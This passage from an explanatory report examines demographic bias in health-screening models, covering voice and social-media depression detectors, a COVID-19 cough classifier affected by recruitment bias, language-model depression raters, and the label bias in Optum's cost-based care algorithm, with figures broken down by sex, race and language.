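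*Adversarial training* here means training a network to rewrite the features so that they still predict depression but no longer predict sex. It worked better on the features most related to depression than on those left after the deletions, even though the first set included the pitch measures that reveal sex.

The result in the last row is promising but fragile. Yang and colleagues chose it as the best of 13 versions tested on the same 107 people, and detecting one more depressed man would raise the sensitivity for men by seven percentage points. Most of the 13 versions flagged significantly more men than were depressed. The network was also trained to predict depression while it rewrote the features, so the gain in accuracy may have little to do with removing information about sex.

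### A commercial depression screen

Kintsugi, an American company, developed software to detect depression from ordinary speech. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited 14,898 adults through social media and asked them to talk about their day for at least 25 seconds. Three of the five researchers worked for the company. The team trained the model on 10,442 of the participants and tested it on the other 4,456. They counted a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a slightly longer version of the PHQ-8, as depression.

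| Group | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% | 31.1% |
| Men | 59.3% | 16.1% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 28.2% |
| 60 or over | 63.4% | 13.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.3% | 31.4% |
| Black | 72.4% | 24.1% |
| White | 70.7% | 27.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% | 22.5% |

The software missed 41% of the depressed men and 26% of the depressed women, but it raised false alarms twice as often for healthy women as for healthy men. Balanced accuracy was about 71.5% for both sexes, so reporting only that figure would have hidden these differences. The differences between racial groups are less certain because the groups were smaller.

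Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too few men (only 27% of the training data), or that it may associate a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression. The second explanation fits better, because a shortage of men should make the model worse at telling depressed men from healthy ones, whereas it seems to have given men lower scores in general. As in the step-count example, a separate threshold for men would probably close much of the gap.

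These figures leave out the fifth of participants for whom the software gave no clear result, and they come from a sample in which over 45% of people scored as depressed. If the rate were 8.6%, the American rate that Mazur and colleagues cite for major depressive episodes, only about one in five of those flagged would be depressed.

The researchers excluded 6,574 people, nearly a third of those otherwise eligible, because their audio was unusable. The paper doesn't show whether some groups lost more recordings than others. The researchers also converted every file to the same format, which reduces differences between devices but can't restore sound that a poor microphone never captured.

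In slides for the FDA, Kintsugi called the software "language-agnostic" and "invisible to the patient", although the published test used only English and reported no results by accent. Kintsugi has since closed and released its models publicly, so other researchers can test them on other languages and accents.

Men don't always fare worse. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reached 82% accuracy on an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, and its best systems worked better for young and middle-aged men. The vocal signs of depression may also differ between the sexes. The review *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* cites a study of 61 older Koreans in which different vocal features were associated with depression in men and women.

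A voice model's measured accuracy can depend as much on the questionnaire it is tested against as on the choice of speakers. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied one voice model to recordings of pregnant women and compared its scores with two depression questionnaires. For the same recordings, the AUC was 0.645 against one questionnaire and 0.510 against the other, the PHQ-8, which includes questions about bodily symptoms that pregnancy itself can cause.

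### Language as a proxy for illness

Language had a clearer effect in *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models that detect cognitive impairment, including Alzheimer's disease, in short recordings of 2,058 people. Sensitivity was 57 to 62% for English speakers and 44 to 48% for Spanish speakers. One model also uses a transcript, and the transcription software got 13% of the words wrong in English, 35% in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin.

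The gap between age groups was larger, with sensitivity of about 46% for people aged 80 or over and 77 to 83% for younger groups. Giving more weight to under-represented groups during training raised sensitivity for the oldest group to 59% in one model and 55% in the other. Adding recordings to the training data raised it to only 50% in the first model and hardly changed it in the second. Both methods require knowing which group each speaker belongs to.

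The Mandarin recordings had a different problem, because they all came from people with mild cognitive impairment. A model could classify them all correctly just by recognising the language, and it would then label a healthy Mandarin speaker as impaired. Haghbin and colleagues noticed this and checked their models on a separate, balanced set of Mandarin recordings.

### How the COVID-19 volunteers were recruited

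A similar defect is much harder to notice when the cue is a cough instead of a language. Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that software could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or voice. By July 2022 there were 93 such papers, and 44 of them reported performance above 0.90 on the AUC or a similar measure. The British government commissioned a large dataset to check these claims. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, analysed recordings from 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had a positive laboratory (PCR) test. Each volunteer read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times and coughed.

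The volunteers came from two sources, which *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. About 61% came from REACT-1, a survey that sent swabs to randomly chosen people in England, and most of them were uninfected. The rest came from the national Test and Trace service, and most of them were infected. People generally went to Test and Trace because they had symptoms, had met an infected person or had tested positive at home. The researchers needed the second source because a random survey finds few infected people.

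As a result, 90.7% of the people who tested positive had respiratory symptoms, compared with 20.9% of those who tested negative. This is *recruitment bias*, in which the way people enter a study creates or strengthens a link between the illness and something else about them.

### Accuracy after matching

When Coppock and colleagues divided the volunteers at random into training and test sets, as earlier studies had done, their best model reached an AUC of 0.846. They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people with the same mix of ages, sexes, symptoms and recruitment sources. In this set, a cough gave no clue about whether someone was infected, and the AUC fell to 0.619.

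The table compares the audio model with a simple rule that counts anyone with symptoms as infected. The general population is simulated, and 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people in it have symptoms.

| | Volunteers as recruited | General population | Matched volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people with symptoms | 96% | 65% | 93% |
| Uninfected people with symptoms | 27% | 20% | 93% |
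| AUC of the symptom rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| AUC of the audio model | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

In the first two columns, the audio model does no better than asking people whether they feel ill. About two-thirds of the volunteers with symptoms were infected, but in a general population where 2% are infected, about 6% of people with symptoms would be. A model that learned only to detect symptoms would therefore look accurate in the study but raise many false alarms in the general population.

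A screening model can be biased even if no column in the data names a group. Symptoms and infection are more strongly linked among the volunteers than in the population because of who was invited, and the model learns this link from the recordings. Age, sex or an unrelated symptom can become a clue in the same way if it affects who takes part. The people misclassified would probably be smokers and people with asthma who cough without being infected, and infected people who have no symptoms.

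Ordinary checks didn't reveal the problem. The AUC was still 0.80 in a test set that included regions, ethnicities and first languages missing from the training data, and 0.82 among people who joined later. Those volunteers had joined the same way as the rest, so the same shortcut still worked.

The matched figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a real screen, because symptoms are real evidence of infection and matching removes their value to show what the sound adds. To assess practical use, Coppock and colleagues compared the audio model with a symptom checklist that also included age, sex, ethnicity and smoking. In the simulated population, the AUC was 0.757 for the checklist, 0.733 for the audio and 0.787 for both together. The recordings added a little, but whether that made the combined screen more useful depended on how common the infection was and how serious it was to isolate someone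 needlessly. In another research team's data, the checklist beat the audio by a wider margin, 0.81 to 0.68.

Even the 0.62 may not come entirely from the infection. Many volunteers already knew their test results when they made the recordings, which could have affected their mood or where they recorded. Coppock and colleagues ran further tests, which suggested that hidden differences of this kind explain part of the remaining accuracy, but they consider the results inconclusive.

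### Removing the speaker's identity

Budd and colleagues produced an anonymised public version of the COVID-19 data. They removed the spoken sentence, because a voice can identify a person, and grouped or altered other details until at least three people shared each combination. They kept the coughs, breaths, symptoms and test results.

Leaving out the spoken sentence would have done little about recruitment bias. In the full dataset, a model that used only three coughs had an AUC of 0.809 with a random split and 0.577 after matching. The random-split AUC was therefore inflated by about as much without the sentence as with it. The coughs also contained the misleading clue, which came from how people had joined the study.

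Anonymisation also made some kinds of bias harder to find. Budd and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains a model on the data report its accuracy by demographic group, but the public version leaves out ethnicity and first language. It still includes symptoms, so users can match people on them. Without that information, outside researchers would have had no direct way to discover that the model was mostly detecting symptoms.

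Removing names would not have changed the results for anxiety and depression, because the models used only sound. Mazur and colleagues never collected participants' names, and their software still missed depression in far more men than women.

A stronger method alters the voice so that nobody can recognise the speaker. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) found that a specialist rated speech disorders as about equally severe before and after such a change, with no detectable difference between the sexes. *The Impact of Speech Anonymization on Pathology and Its Limits* (2024) found that altering voices protected the identities of adults and children equally well, but in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) some systems hid one sex better than the other. Altering a voice can therefore hide the speaker while preserving signs of illness, but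 it doesn't necessarily hide the speaker's sex, so a depression screen could still give men lower scores.

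## Detecting depression from social media posts

Depression can affect the words people choose in social media posts. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that the most consistent sign is more frequent use of first-person words such as "I" and "my". People with depression also express negative emotions more often.

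Older classifiers turn everything a user has written into a list of numbers. Some count single words, and others count the words in each category of a fixed dictionary, such as anger, anxiety and first-person pronouns. *Topic models* group words that tend to occur together, such as "worthless" and "crap". The classifier learns a weight for each number from users whose condition researchers already know, then adds up the weighted numbers for a new user to get a risk score.

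Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can assess posts for signs of depression without being trained for the task. A researcher pastes the posts into a prompt and asks for a rating. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a benchmark of depressive emotions in posts. The best model without task-specific training had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for a model trained for the task.

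### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to find depressed users is to search for posts such as "I have been diagnosed with depression" and treat everyone else as healthy. Like the search-engine studies, this selects for people who are open about being ill, and it also misses those who have not been diagnosed. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression, so fewer of them may have a diagnosis to announce.

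Questionnaires can reach people who never post about their health, but only if they agree to answer and to share their posts. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) cite research in which the most depressed participants tended to drop out early. Their own data came from users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Of these users, 82% scored above the usual cut-off for depression. Questionnaire answers can also be unreliable. When the researchers had a language model compare users' answers with what they told the chatbot, it found a clear contradiction in 10% of cases.

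Annotators can label posts for depression even when the writer hasn't disclosed it or completed a questionnaire. But they have only the posts to judge from, so if someone's depression doesn't show in the ways they expect, they label that person as healthy in the training data.

Models can also learn quirks of how researchers built a dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, point out that three Reddit datasets differ in the forums and period they cover and in how depressed users were identified. Like the phone models, these classifiers often do much worse on a new dataset. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) attributes this to shortcuts that work only in the original data.

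### Gender and race in two Twitter datasets

Aguirre and colleagues examined two widely used Twitter datasets. The smaller one, CLPsych, had 475 users who had announced a depression diagnosis and 475 controls of similar age and gender. The larger one, Multitask, had 1,400 of each and included some of the same people. Neither dataset recorded race, so the researchers used software to infer race and gender from the users' vocabulary and kept only the users whose group it identified with at least 95% confidence.

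White people and women were over-represented in both datasets, compared with the mix expected from Twitter's American users and national depression rates. Hispanic people were the smallest group, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. They had so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that they had to combine them as "people of colour". The table shows the F1 score for each group on each dataset, including two versions of Multitask that they rebalanced.

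| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, matched to national depression rates | Multitask, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generally do worse for people of colour. The table only partly supports this, because women of colour had the worst result in one dataset and the best in the other. The groups are so small that a few unusual users could produce this reversal.

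F1 also depends on the share of a group that is depressed. A classifier that finds 75% of depressed people and wrongly flags 25% of healthy ones has an F1 of 0.75 if half the group is depressed, but only 0.47 if 15% is. The controls in CLPsych were matched by age and gender but not by race, so the share of depressed users could differ between racial groups. That probably doesn't fully explain the differences in F1, because the error rates also differed between groups, by an average of 13 to 25 percentage points depending on the dataset and the measure.

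The researchers first tested whether the disparity arose because the classifier had too few examples from some groups. Even with equal numbers from each group, it made more errors for people of colour than for White users. Adding more users from the well-represented groups kept improving its accuracy for the other groups, so some signs of depression carry over from one group to another.

Rebalancing the Multitask dataset narrowed the gap, but largely by lowering scores for everyone except men of colour. With equal groups, the score for men of colour rose by only 0.03, while White users' scores fell by 0.15. Matching the data to national depression rates helped men of colour more, but White users' scores still fell by 0.09. The researchers had to discard users to balance the data, which probably explains much of the decline.

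They also checked whether the usual signs of depression appeared in every group. In Multitask, depressed users wrote "I" or "we" more often than controls in every group except men of colour, the group for which the classifier worked worst. In CLPsych, this difference was missing for both women and men of colour, yet the classifier did well for the men. The lack of a difference in pronoun use can therefore explain only part of the errors.

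Giving the classifier each user's inferred race and gender made no significant difference. This isn't very surprising, because a simple model of this kind can use group membership only to raise or lower the score of everyone in a group. It can't learn that the word "I" is a warning sign in one group but not in another.

### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested this difference directly. They recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and the same mix of men and women. Participants reported their own race, shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, so the depression labels didn't depend on anyone announcing a diagnosis.

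White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but their use did not rise with the severity of their depression. Their use varied about as much from person to person as it did among White participants, so a lack of variation can't explain why it wasn't linked to depression.

The researchers also found 23 topics of negative emotion associated with depression in the sample as a whole. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, were associated with depression only in White participants.

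This was unexpected, because *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of earlier research, describes the link between using "I" and depression as weak but well replicated, and cites a suggestion that it holds equally across ages and genders. The link may not hold across languages either. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that "I" was not an important sign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, perhaps because depressed users often left out the subjects of sentences.

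Rai and colleagues then trained separate models on Black and White participants' posts, using similar amounts of text. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Training data | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

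Training on Black participants' posts did not improve predictions for Black participants. A second type of model, which used a neural network's embeddings of the text, showed the same pattern with lower correlations. The model trained on Black participants' posts did slightly better on White participants, but with 434 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is unlikely to be.

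Suppose a fifth of each group is depressed and a screen flags the fifth with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, these correlations imply that the screen would find about 38% of depressed White users and 25% of depressed Black users, compared with 20% for random selection.

More balanced data helps when a model was trained on too few people from a group to learn how they express depression. It wouldn't help much here, because this model was trained on equal numbers of Black and White participants and its features still contained little information about depression in the Black participants. A separate threshold for Black participants wouldn't help much either, as with uninsured people in the phone study.

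A much larger sample might reveal signs of depression that a sample of 434 people can't. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression in Black people may show in other kinds of words or in tone and rate of speech, or may not show in language at all. They also cite reports that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities where mental illness carries a stigma. Some people may therefore be less willing to reveal depression on Facebook than in a private conversation. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

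The errors could also mislead health authorities that use posts to look for rising depression in a population. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, warns of "profound public health implications" if the software misses many Black people.

### Neural networks and language models

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested whether the language model GPT-4o-mini would be less biased than Mental-RoBERTa, a smaller neural network pretrained on mental health text and then trained for the task. They used transcripts of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, which voice researchers had also analysed. Because the data came from interviews, the results may not apply to social media posts. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o-mini with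 much stronger models.

The researchers tried two corrections on the network. *Worst-group training* concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst, and the *fairness penalty* discourages differences in error between groups. For GPT-4o-mini, they first added a list of language cues to the prompt, and then an instruction to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics. The GPT-4o-mini results in the table are for prompts with one labelled example.

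| Model and correction | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, uncorrected | 39% | 53% | 67% | 73% |
| Network, worst-group training | 73% | 82% | 70% | 73% |
| Network, fairness penalty | 77% | 81% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 74% | 81% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini, language cues | 80% | 85% | 70% | 78% |
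| GPT-4o-mini, cues and fairness instruction | 78% | 81% | 70% | 77% |

Worst-group training gave the best balance for the network, but the researchers also evened out the numbers of depressed and healthy men and women, which may account for part of the improvement. The fairness instruction appears to have reduced GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity gap from seven percentage points to three. But only 19 men and 23 women were depressed, so one person changes a group's sensitivity by four or five points. Junias and colleagues call the original gap statistically significant, but the p-value in their table is 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Adding two more examples to the plain prompt also shrank the gap, mainly because sensitivity for women fell to 71%.

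The results by race are harder to interpret because only nine Black and three Hispanic participants were depressed. Of the depressed participants, the uncorrected network found 71% of the White group, 46% of the Black group and none of the three Hispanic people. With the fairness penalty it found at least 98% in every group, but it achieved this equality by flagging almost everyone. Its balanced accuracy of about 57% means that it also flagged roughly 85% of healthy people.

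GPT-4o-mini was most accurate for Black participants, with a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 69% for Hispanic and 66% for White participants. This is the reverse of the Facebook result, possibly because interviewers ask people about their lives and feelings, which Facebook users may never mention. The fairness instruction did not change the 26-point difference in sensitivity between Black and White participants.

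The text used to train a language model can also bias it before anyone collects depression data. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, tested seven older models on speech transcripts in English, Spanish and Dutch. One was trained on Reddit, where about 68% of users are men, and its accuracy differed by about 20 points between men and women. Age generally made a bigger difference than gender. Balancing the data by age raised one model's balanced accuracy from 63% to 75% in English but lowered it from 71% to 50% in Spanish. Each test used only about 31 transcripts, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

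### Newer language models

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) tested five language models, including GPT-5 Mini, on interviews with 555 people whom clinicians had also assessed. All five classified depression more accurately in men than in women. The best, GPT-4.1 Mini, classified 91% of men and 82% of women correctly.

These figures are a poor measure of bias, because only 14.6% of the participants were depressed. If 10% of the men and 19% of the women were depressed, a program that always answered "no" would be right for 90% of the men and 81% of the women, almost the same as GPT-4.1 Mini.

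The result of such an audit can also depend on the exact model and prompt. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied them all to 189 interviews. Women's questionnaire scores were slightly higher than men's, but 16% of the raters found the opposite. Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed about whether to flag a participant 40% of the time. Adjusting each rater's threshold with 40 labelled cases reduced this to 20%.

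*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on matching posts in English and Chinese. Overall accuracy was similar, but the models were less likely to choose the higher severity ratings when prompted in Chinese. A screen that uses the same severity threshold for both languages could therefore miss more Chinese-speaking users.

Tieleman and colleagues achieved much better predictions from conversations with the Ash chatbot, with a correlation of 0.67 and an AUC of 0.88 on 422 users. Users of a mental health chatbot often describe their mood and sleep in detail, so prediction is easier than from ordinary posts. The AUC doesn't show whether the model works equally well for everyone.

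### What remains after deleting usernames

Deleting a username leaves the dialect, topics and style of the posts in place. The Twitter datasets had no names or other identifying details, but Aguirre and colleagues could still estimate users' race and gender. Their software, which used only individual words, picked the correct racial group out of four for 82% of people in its own test data, and a similar program identified gender correctly for 83%. A depression classifier receives the same words, so it can pick up the same clues. Hospitals that redact race from clinical notes face a similar problem.

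The missing names also made the audit less certain. With permission, Aguirre and colleagues recovered the names of 622 CLPsych users and inferred their groups from those instead. Black users and men appeared over-represented, although the vocabulary had suggested that men were under-represented. Only the shortage of Hispanic users was clear with both methods. Software could still make a good guess about a user's group from the anonymised data, but the researchers could not be sure how many people from each group the dataset contained.

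Dialect is an imperfect guide to race, because not all Black Americans use African American English and some people who use it are not Black (*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, 2025). Dialect can still affect errors, because standard language tools consistently perform worse on African American English, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026). The same paper cites an experiment in which language models did considerably worse on test questions that people had rewritten in the dialect than on questions to which software had added the dialect's typical grammar. Dialect therefore seems to be more than a set of features that a filter could find and delete.

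## A care-need algorithm that did not use race

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients get extra help with complex illnesses. The software uses insurance claims, which show how often people saw a doctor, what treatment they had and what it cost. Like phone and watch data, claims record what people did, which depends on money, free time and trust in doctors as well as on health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined Impact Pro, one of the most widely used of these programs, from the health services company Optum. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

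### How the algorithm selected patients

The hospital in the study ran a programme that offered extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so the hospital used the algorithm to decide who should get a place. The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's own doctor to consider it.

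The score was meant to show who needed care, but Optum trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the scores with spending and illness.

The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

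Both results can be true because insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them received treatment late. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

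### Label bias

*Label bias* arises when the recorded outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Here, the label was spending and the outcome that mattered was the need for care. The following example is hypothetical.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Total spending | $10,000 | $8,000 |
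| Selected if the cut-off is $10,000 | Yes | No |

The two patients are equally ill, but a model that perfectly predicts spending selects only A. Patient B would need a fifth condition to reach the cut-off. At equal scores, people like B therefore have 25% more conditions than people like A, close to the 26.3% difference in the real data.

Deleting B's name and race doesn't change the $8,000, and the model can still predict low spending from last year's small bills and lack of specialist visits. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because B's spending really will be lower.

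*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the argument that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. This is broadly right, but the choice of inputs can increase or reduce the bias. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that leaving out a variable can improve predictions of the true outcome.

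Suppose *Y* is the true need, *Y′* the recorded label, *Z* the variable in question and *X* the other inputs. Their condition is that Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs. This means that among people who are alike on the other inputs, a higher *Z* goes with greater need but a lower label, or the reverse. If the model's prediction is also linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out predicts the true need at least as well as including it.

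Distance from a hospital could predict greater need but lower spending. Suppose two patients made the same number of visits last year, but one lives two hours away. That patient was probably sicker, to have made the journey so often, but may cost less next year because the journey discourages visits. A spending model that includes distance would lower the score of the patient with the greater need. An engineer can measure how distance relates to spending, but cannot measure how it relates to need without data on need, which are missing. Deleting variables is therefore an unreliable way to correct a biased label.

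### Correcting the selection

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a correction at the 97th percentile cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) presents 46.5% as the share an unbiased algorithm would select. That is probably too high, because the simulation never brought in sicker White patients from below the cut-off. It also used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was supposed to predict, which no real model would have in advance.

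A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the selected group |
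|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, even though the model still did not use race. The new group accounted for less of the total spending but more of the illness, which suits a programme for people with complex needs.

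Optum repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers then worked with the company to train a version on a label that combined health and cost. This version, which still did not use race as an input, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

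The new labels may also understate Black patients' needs, because they count only diagnosed chronic conditions. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was wider than the measured gap, both before and after the correction.

### Optum's reply

Optum did not dispute the figures but called the conclusions "misleading" in a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said the research had confirmed that its model predicted costs well. It also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information intended for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

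In the study, doctors seem to have corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The enrolled patients also had no more chronic conditions than the random selection. Practical constraints, such as which clinics took part, may explain some of this.

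In a later email quoted by Massive Science, Optum said that the study had "grossly mischaracterized" a tool for predicting costs, and that one health system had used it incorrectly. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement, in which it described selecting patients as one of the score's intended uses. Predicting costs was normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

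Care programmes exist partly to save money, and spending can be a reasonable label when the purpose is financial. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that avoidable costs would be a better one, because the programmes save money by preventing emergencies.

Predicting total spending is easier to justify in Medicare Advantage, in which the American government pays private insurers to cover people who are mostly over 65. The payments have to reflect what each person's care is likely to cost. But a group's past spending can be a poor guide to what it needs. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two ways to adjust the payments, tested on data from more than 4.3 million people. One changes how much the formula pays for particular health conditions, and the other adjusts its predictions afterwards. Both met targets for fairer spending without making the predictions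 less accurate. Somebody still has to decide what level of spending would be fair, because that can't be worked out from past bills.

### Whether adding race would help

Adding race to Optum's spending model would probably have changed little, because Black patients cost only about 3 or 4% more than White patients with the same score. It might have raised Black patients' scores slightly, but not nearly enough to reflect the 26% more chronic conditions they had at the same score.

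Including race in a model can be more useful when the outcome it is trained to predict is measured well. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults from a national survey that includes laboratory tests. They assumed that people benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that used only age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. For example, it estimated a 1.15% risk for a slim 30-year-old Asian patient, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes.

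The model no longer made these systematic errors when it used race and ethnicity as inputs. Without these inputs, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test that was likely to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients would have a test they were better off without. Leaving out race and ethnicity was intended to protect minorities but made their screening worse, contrary to what many people expect from a group-blind model.

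The practical benefit may be smaller than these percentages suggest. AJMC's *Study Examines the Role of Race in Disease Risk Models* reports that using race made risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer more accurate, but improved medical decisions less than expected. One likely reason is that a better estimate mainly changes decisions for people near the threshold for testing, who have little to gain or lose from a test.

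Many doctors object to race in such formulas because it can encourage the belief that racial differences in health are biological. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Others prefer to decide case by case. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for when to keep race or ancestry as a variable.

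### What has changed since 2019

Government Technology reports that New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, the day after the study was published. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it.

Similar labels remained common in other healthcare models. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. These models predict hospital use, which depends on illness but also on insurance, local services and willingness to seek care. The researchers found no studies that had compared the models' performance for Black and White patients.

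In the Commonwealth Fund podcast episode *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer warned that algorithms will learn bad lessons from medical records and insurance claims unless their developers are very careful. In June 2026 he joined another podcast, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, to discuss how far the industry had come since his study. Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight* reports that nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias.

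### Recorded diagnoses as labels

Behavioural screens rarely use spending as a label, but many use a recorded diagnosis, which also depends on access to care. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes underdiagnosis in medical data to poor care and to barriers that keep vulnerable people from getting care.

Suppose developers train a model on medical records to detect high blood pressure from smartwatch data. Two groups each include 100 people with the condition, but doctors have diagnosed 80 in the first group and only 50 in the second. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would find only those 80 and 50 people. If the developers tested it against the same records, they would measure a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, because the 70 undiagnosed people would count as healthy.

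A real model would reproduce this difference only to the extent that the watch data indicate who is likely to have a diagnosis. They plausibly do, since they can indicate age and sex, and diagnosis rates may vary with both.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this problem in diabetes prediction. When they used a doctor's diagnosis as the label, the model underestimated risk, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The model received patients' race as an input, but this did not correct the label, and removing race would not have revealed the missing diagnoses.

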